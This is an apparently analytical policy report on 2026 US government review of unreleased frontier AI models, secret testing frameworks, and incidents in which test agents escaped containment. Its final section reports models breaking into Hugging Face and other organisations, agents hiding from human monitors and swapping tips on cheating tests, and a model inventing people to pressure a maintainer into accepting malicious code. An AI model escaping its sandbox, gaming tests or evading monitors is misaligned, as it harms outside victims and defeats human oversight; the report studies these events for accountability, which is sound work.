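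The published commitments also apparently leave out models that Anthropic uses only internally, such as Model 2, because early access applies before a "broad release". Officials know the least about these models. Anthropic decides, at least at first, which jailbreaks are significant and which models advance the frontier enough to qualify.

### What other labs could learn from it

One person familiar with the order told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House". OpenAI, which was about to launch GPT-5.6, was the first test of that prediction.

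OpenAI told the government about GPT-5.6 early. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had been showing officials the model for about a month by 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The export order on Anthropic cannot have caused these briefings, because they began before it. The alarm over Mythos and the executive order of 2 June, which invited labs to share models before release, are better explanations.

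The clearer change came afterwards, when OpenAI accepted government limits on a launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of its next model, the first such request to an American lab before a release. Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick also called Altman to warn against a public release without approval, although OpenAI had already agreed to a delay. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20 customers. Altman told staff that complying was the quickest way to a wide release.

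Early disclosure thus protected neither lab from restrictions. Anthropic had told officials its launch date and, by its account, received their approval, but they changed their minds within three days. OpenAI got tighter limits than it had expected but did not have to withdraw a product that people were already using. A withdrawal is probably worse for a company than a late launch. It was a particular concern for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because investors dislike products that a government official can shut down.

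Officials wanted labs to learn from the episode that BIS can restrict who gets their models. When a congressman asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next lab come forward, he replied that any lab tempted to skip the route in the executive order had now seen that power. In the self-reporting model, the threat of such restrictions raises L, what a lab loses if the government finds out by itself. But the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI also raises C, what a lab loses by telling the government.

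Suppose the episode adds $1 billion to the illustrative lab's L, making it $2.5 billion, and $200 million to C, raising the net cost of telling from $350 million to $550 million. A lab about to launch, with a 90% chance of discovery, now expects silence to cost $2.25 billion, so it tells officials. A lab that keeps its model in house, with a 20% chance of discovery, expects silence to cost $500 million, which is less than the cost of telling, so it still says nothing. The chance of discovery at which a lab would start telling falls only from about 23% to 22%. These figures are invented, but they show how one order could make labs much more eager to brief officials about products while barely affecting what they reveal about internal models.

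Export law could make labs even warier of disclosing an internal model. The legally strongest part of the order concerned foreign employees who work with the weights, and a lab has such employees whether or not it releases anything. If officials learned of an unreleased model that frightened them, a similar letter could bar much of the research staff from it. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The public might also never hear of the letter. The June order became known within hours because Anthropic announced it and customers lost access to a product. A letter about an internal model would affect no customers, and a lab anxious about its investors might not announce it.

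Labs could also respond by telling their business partners less, for instance by forbidding outside testers to share what they find. Officials would then lose the route by which they heard about Fable 5. So far, Anthropic has instead invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and is working with Amazon on the severity scale. On 26 June, the think tank CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other labs' models and grade them. The two agencies would also meet the labs every month (CNAS, 2026). Such a process would have settled the main factual dispute of 12 June before anyone sent a letter. Labs would also have less to fear from reporting a jailbreak if they could predict how officials would treat the report.

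The public evidence therefore suggests that labs now tell officials earlier about models they plan to release, although the order was only one of several causes. It can't show whether labs now tell officials less about other models, because a lab that decided to say less would be unlikely to announce it. Anthropic, which had suffered most from the June order, still disclosed Model 2 voluntarily in August. But that was a public report about a model it had no plans to release, written after the government had lifted the controls, and other labs may not do the same.

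## Classified review of unreleased models, May to December 2026

Until May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only labs with announced agreements to let CAISI test their models. For anything else, American officials depended on briefings like those about Mythos. By August the government had a standing process for examining models from most of the leading American labs before release. The labs know the rules of this process, which have never been made public.

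### CAISI's agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to MeriTalk, they build on the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI had since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and that labs may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers learn little about what a model can do if it only refuses their requests. A version without safeguards is also closer to the "helpful-only" variants that labs often use internally.

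Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. But CAISI was losing influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation the part of its website that described the three new agreements. CAISI has about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the government forced it offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

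In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gizmodo. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as a way for America to keep its lead in AI.

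The ban was either partial or short. The website of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The models named in the list's recent entries are all Chinese, so Americans can find the government's assessments of Chinese models more easily than its assessments of American ones.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump nearly signed an order on AI and cyber security on 21 May. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes how the ceremony collapsed hours beforehand because a top adviser and some technology executives disliked the text. An earlier draft reportedly gave officials 90 days to review a model. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives them up to 30. It sets out the following process:

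1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A lab may ask whether a model it is developing passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model passes, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
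4. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a lab planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

Because the threshold is secret, a lab may have to ask whether its model meets it, and asking reveals that the model exists. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A lab that never asks can truthfully say it did not know its model was covered, much like the firm that avoids auditing itself.

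The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help design a virus, or that deceived its developers, would not meet the order's definition unless it was also good at hacking. A lab may ask about any model under development, but the period of government access depends on a planned release. The order gives a lab no reason to mention a model it means to keep for its own staff.

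Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing or permits for new models. This gives labs limited protection, because it restricts only what that section authorises and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order also shifted responsibility within the government. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Of the three agencies in charge, the NSA seems best equipped for the technical work. The Treasury is not a technical body, and the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, describes CISA as "in tatters", with nearly all its senior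 career officials forced out and no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. This is unfair to CAISI, whose small team includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But the NSA has far more people, and it knows about software flaws and code-breaking methods that CAISI's staff may never have seen. It also seems keen to do the testing. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

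An agency with access to every lab's models would know how close the race was, which no single lab does. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that knowledge can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how officials use it.

### What the unpublished framework reportedly contains

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, and the next day it briefed companies on the text. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with smaller companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

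Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed people who attended or were briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

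During the review, high-security facilities would hold the submitted models, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Axios adds that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a lab's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government studied it. If so, this would be the first federal rule to restrict internal deployment. But the June order also calls for protection against "insider risk" when a lab gives the government access, so the limit might instead apply to the people handling the government's copy.

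The difference matters a good deal to a lab. If losing the use of its best model for a month cost the illustrative lab in the self-reporting model another $100 million, the net cost of telling the government would rise from $350 million to $450 million. The lab would tell the government only if the chance of discovery were at least 30%, rather than about 23%. A restriction meant to make internal use safer would then give labs another reason to hide that use.

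Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine roughly what customers would get, and would not spend their month on a model that the lab was about to change. But they would also learn about each model late. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so a review in the final 30 days would have begun after about five months of possible internal use.

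The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. The omission is strange from a security point of view, because a lab can withdraw a closed model if officials find a problem but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An early review would therefore be more valuable for open-weight models. But the open-weight models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which a voluntary American scheme would hardly reach.

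Developers disagree about whether the omission helps them. Some companies trying to catch up with the leaders may benefit from one less hurdle. According to Nolan, others worry that customers might prefer closed models because the government had in effect approved them. The day after the meeting, Mitchell reported that officials were already considering adding open models.

### How voluntary it proved

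The White House asked OpenAI in June, before the framework existed, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan reported that Sam Altman told staff about the request on 24 June. The first 20 or so customers got the model on 26 June, and the public launch followed on 9 July. The request therefore delayed general access by at most 13 days, and probably less, because OpenAI had already expected to release the model in stages. The short delay supports Altman's view that complying was the quickest way to a wide release.

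The request also divided Trump's supporters. David Sacks wrote that America had set out a year earlier to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Also on 24 June, *US Government Reportedly Urging Meta To Share Its AI Models* (Moon, 2026) covered reports that officials were pressing Meta to submit its models for review. Meta was the most prominent American lab missing from CAISI's announced agreements. Six weeks later it attended the White House meeting. It may have wanted to join anyway, but it had just seen the government take Anthropic's best models off the market and hold back OpenAI's. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. By the end of July, before any framework was in force, officials had seen at least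 one unreleased model from each of the three leading labs.

In the most serious claim about how the system works, VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". If this is accurate, the review is now close to the licensing that the June order disclaims.

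The claim is hard to assess because VandeHei names neither the models nor a source for it. "Pulled back" could describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and perhaps GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. A "rejected" model would be new, and no lab has announced one, but a lab would have little wish to, and the June order provides for nondisclosure requirements. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed another part of the story, that it asked labs to pause research on encryption. Officials have probably delayed more releases than the public has heard about, since they now see most models early and have shown that they will act. It is unknown whether they have ever stopped a release permanently.

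### The lawsuit and the 30 records

The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit asks for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it, the names of participants and the process for choosing trusted partners. The complaint also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched on 14 July to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The nonprofit did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

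In mid-September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises the index that came with the reply.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
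|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling labs which partners could have a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cyber law, confidential business information |

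The 28 messages average one every three days over 12 weeks, so officials were approving labs' customers routinely. The first was sent five weeks before the framework was finished. For legal authority, the government could point only to the draft order, which was written three days after the failed signing ceremony and includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

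The national security ground is odd because it applies only to properly classified information, and on 3 August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Defending the decision to keep it private, the official said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the government classified the framework later, or the official was mistaken. A court could ask which, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

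Protect Democracy argued that it needed the records quickly because labs release new models every few weeks, so rules disclosed a year later would describe reviews that had long ended. The government has gained that delay by refusing to release the records. Congress was also debating whether to extend legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September. The protections come from a 2015 law and prevent companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats. GOLD EAGLE relies on them, but legislators had not seen the programme's terms.

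### Smaller companies and the British

Companies outside the White House meeting were also uncertain about the framework. Some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Axios' sources expected it to exclude many firms with less advanced models. Those firms would avoid a review, but they would also miss the conversations in which officials and their largest competitors decide what counts as a safe model.

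The choice of trusted partners affects many more businesses. A bank on the list can use a new model to find holes in its systems weeks before criminals can buy access to anything similar, while other banks have to wait and may not know the list exists. The Mondaq commentary on the order points out that the government now helps decide both whether a model needs special treatment and who gets early access to it.

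Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments could be trusted partners. In September, Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Politico*. A British official confirmed the request to *Bloomberg*. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations.

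A senior administration official said that the labs were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". American testers may always have gone first, but UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June, so missing Mythos 5.1 was a loss of access. In *AI 2027*, Britain remains uninformed because of a badly worded agreement with the lab, whereas in this case the lab's own government asked for the delay.

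The American reason is sensible, because a model that can break into federal networks is dangerous in anyone else's hands until those networks are fixed, and every additional copy or user makes a leak more likely. But the request also delays UK AISI, the tester that has published the most useful results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have found some that it could not publicise. If UK AISI finds a serious flaw three weeks before launch instead of seven, the lab has less time to fix it and more reason to launch anyway.

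### Secret tests and secret rules

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, labs could train their models to score just below the threshold, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry American officials most. Some of the tests may rely on unfixed software flaws. Labs may also show officials more if they trust those officials to keep it confidential. The government's argument about customer lists has some merit too, because thieves could use a list of the companies with early access to a model to work out where to look for it.

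Most of the critics object instead to the secrecy of the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI regulation, compared the framework to a rulebook that fails if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. People who disagree about how much to regulate AI seldom share a complaint like this, which is a reason to take it seriously.

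Protect Democracy adds that secret rules make mistakes hard to correct. Courts can't review a decision they don't know about, a company left off the list of partners can't find out why, and independent researchers who study how models misbehave can't tell whether the government already tests for the same thing. The nonprofit also worries about favouritism, and in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) it points out that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies for refusing certain uses of their technology.

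The critics have the better argument about the rules themselves. A hostile state would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which office decides, or how a lab can appeal. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had a public procedure and a way to appeal. George Davida feared that such a system would become compulsory, which did not happen to cryptographers but may be happening to AI labs.

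Whether to publish the list of partners is harder to decide, because the names could help thieves but secrecy makes favouritism easy. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners and the number in each industry, and show the names to a congressional committee.

### Proposals for a different system

Some proposals would give civilians more of the work. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could still ask the NSA to run the classified cyber tests. The main benefit would be that an office with no interest in exploiting software flaws would receive the results and decide what to publish.

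Such an office would need money and legal standing, and CAISI has little of either. Transformer describes two bills that would help. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and allow it $20 million a year, the most that House rules permit. The draft Great American AI Act would allow $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI appears to have. It would also require frontier labs to hire a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. The bill was unlikely to pass this Congress, partly because most Democrats disliked how broadly it would override state laws.

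Jake Taylor, who helped set up CAISI, wants the government to build standardised tests that anyone can use. Protect Democracy (2026) cites his proposal in its lawsuit. Public tests would let outsiders check the claims of labs and officials. But labs can train for them, so the government would probably still need some secret tests.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed something more ambitious, a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the biggest labs shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

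The plan does address models that a lab keeps for internal use, which the June order and the framework barely cover. Evaluators who work inside a lab could notice a model that it never intends to release, much as resident inspectors see what happens in a nuclear plant between official reports. The waiting period would also apply to internal use, where most of the risk from automated AI research lies. But if the evaluators reported to the NSA, officials would know far more about unreleased models than they do now, while the public might still know nothing.

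## AI models that broke into outside systems: who was told and who investigated

Governments normally start reviewing an unreleased model when a lab submits it. In July 2026, an OpenAI prototype instead came to official attention because it had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own model was responsible. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI had disclosed that models had targeted real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

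### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The company ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never planned to release. It had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. Copies of the models escaped this environment on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July the models, mostly the prototype, took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code and data.

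Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent and said the company had told law enforcement, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own test, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

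For at least four days, law enforcement had a report of the attack but nobody could say whose model had carried it out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. A less expert victim might have blamed a foreign state. Players in RAND's exercise on rogue agents worried about this kind of confusion.

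### When each party found out

All dates in the table are from 2026. A blank cell means the date is not publicly known. Irregular is a security company that several labs hire to test their models.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by lab or tester | Notice to victim | Notice to a government | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after the victim had found it | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
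| OpenAI, German wiki | About two months, including part of June | | | By 7 September, to the European Commission | By 7 September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | | Late July | | | 4 August |
| Anthropic, first three | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July for two of the three | | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By 9 September | | 9 September |
| Meta, test by Irregular | | Late July | | | 5 August |
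| Google, test by Irregular | May | Late July | | | 18 September |
| UK AISI, 19 actions | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 28 July, as part of the government | 4 August |

The labs have said the least about what they told governments. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on the Hugging Face intrusion (Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). It is unclear when he was briefed or whether OpenAI briefed him. Anthropic's July account covers its messages to the victims and to Irregular but mentions no government. The labs may have told officials privately, but the public cannot check whether they did.

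OpenAI reported to the European Commission an incident that it had kept from the public. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) describes how agents spent about two months on a nearly dormant programming wiki, swapping tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. Anyone can edit the site, so this was closer to vandalism than to a break-in. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

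Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Europe's AI Act requires labs to report serious incidents within days, while Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover these events. The European Commission received a report and Congress did not, and the simplest explanation is that only the Commission could demand one. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only once the story was about to come out.

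OpenAI's different handling of its two incidents fits the economic model of self-reporting. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI's role was almost certain to be discovered, and OpenAI announced it within two days of the first alert. Discovery was less likely in the wiki incident because the wiki had few readers, and OpenAI did not disclose it. The Hugging Face intrusion was also much more serious, which alone could explain the difference.

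### How one disclosure led to others

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have learned of them without OpenAI's announcement.

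All six runs took place in or through test environments built by Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access on. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular found that other customers' models had also got out of the test environments. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that, according to Irregular's spokesperson, the company notified all the relevant labs in late July. OpenAI's announcement led within about ten days to discoveries at Anthropic, Meta, Google and, through Irregular, OpenAI itself.

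Because these cases share a cause, they are weaker evidence of how often models break out than the number of labs suggests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company turned out to have the same name as a real web domain. It puts the failures at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and failures this rare are easy to miss unless someone looks for them.

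Labs did not always publish incidents promptly after learning of them. OpenAI disclosed its Irregular case on 4 August, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed its own case a day later, and Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 18 September. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) describes Google as keeping the hacks quiet "for months". That is fair counting from the hacks in May, but by Irregular's account Google had known for about seven weeks.

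Irregular knew about all these cases and timed its own report to follow its customers' statements. This is understandable, since the company depends on those customers, but it means officials can't count on private testers for early warning. A law could require testers to report their findings to the government as well as to the lab that pays them.

UK AISI discovered its incident independently when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. They stopped the tests within about an hour. Of 122 runs, 10 contained a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

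Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, since the testers had switched off safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

This was the only case in which a government body knew as soon as anyone did. It took a week to tell the public, about as long as Anthropic had taken, and during that week it contacted GitHub, the platform involved, and others affected.

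### Who investigated

The labs did most of the investigating themselves. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. The three researchers produced a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings OpenAI missed in June and early July, as well as 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The researchers were therefore not asked to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier, which is probably the first question an official would ask.

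The reviewers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a lab's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard to push. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for its own incidents. It gave METR eight weeks, which they can agree to extend, and access to records from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. This access was still Anthropic's choice, and it could presumably refuse next time.

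Hugging Face, the victim, investigated the intrusion without the attacker's records, reconstructing it from more than 17,000 logged events. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one, so the company ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue asked OpenAI to release redacted logs of its agents' actions (Fortune, 2026).

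It is not publicly known whether there is a federal criminal investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened a case. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced any charges, but an investigation could still be under way because federal investigators rarely confirm one before charges.

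State officials acted more openly. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states. The states told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion and wrote that it "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further on 24 August and announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

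California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, according to a *Politico* report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta may have the strongest position of the three, because OpenAI made binding security commitments in 2025 to win approval for its corporate restructuring. If OpenAI broke those commitments, he would not need a law about AI to bring a case.

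The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the US House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July. In their letter, they expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

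The review in the June executive order would probably not have covered the prototype, since OpenAI never meant to release it. Officials learned of the prototype because it attacked a company that was able to detect the attack.

### What the labs concede

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. The responders took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet within a day.

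In its August report, OpenAI admits that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That wording understates what happened, since OpenAI restarted a test two days after discovering a takeover. The company also says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood what the agents' messages to each other meant. If so, a stricter duty to report might have achieved little in early July, because OpenAI could have told officials about a compromised server but not about a danger its own managers had not recognised.

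Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. In July it called its three incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to do what its makers intend), mainly because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, as well as to the faulty test environment.

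The first search had also missed a set of records. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Although Anthropic had published quickly and in good faith, an official who had received only the July account would have undercounted the incidents and had too reassuring an explanation. Early reports are useful, but governments that receive them should expect corrections and ask for them.

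UK AISI, a government tester, similarly admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

### Does a lab commit a crime when its model breaks in?

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, and they can generally charge a company only if someone working for it committed the offence as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. They would therefore have to find a person at the lab who intended the model to enter someone else's computer, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone did.

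Delangue wrote that Hugging Face strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. That helps OpenAI's reputation more than its legal position, because the law does not require malice. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, even though he had not meant to cause damage. He had, however, meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic intended their models to stay inside a test.

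OpenAI's staff seem to have been careless, or at worst reckless, even if they knew enough by 5 July to foresee an attack on outsiders, as a prosecutor might argue. Under the Act, recklessness matters only when someone has already gained access on purpose. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they knew the truth, but such avoidance would be hard to prove against staff who took the compromised system offline and reported the flaw to its maker. A lab that ran a similar test in 2027 without better containment would have a weaker defence, because it could hardly claim that nobody expected trouble.

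Under civil law, a victim can sue for negligence without showing that anyone intended the intrusion, and a state can accuse a company of misleading consumers about safety. The federal Act also lets victims sue, but it excludes claims over negligently designed software. This probably explains why the attorneys general cited consumer protection law.

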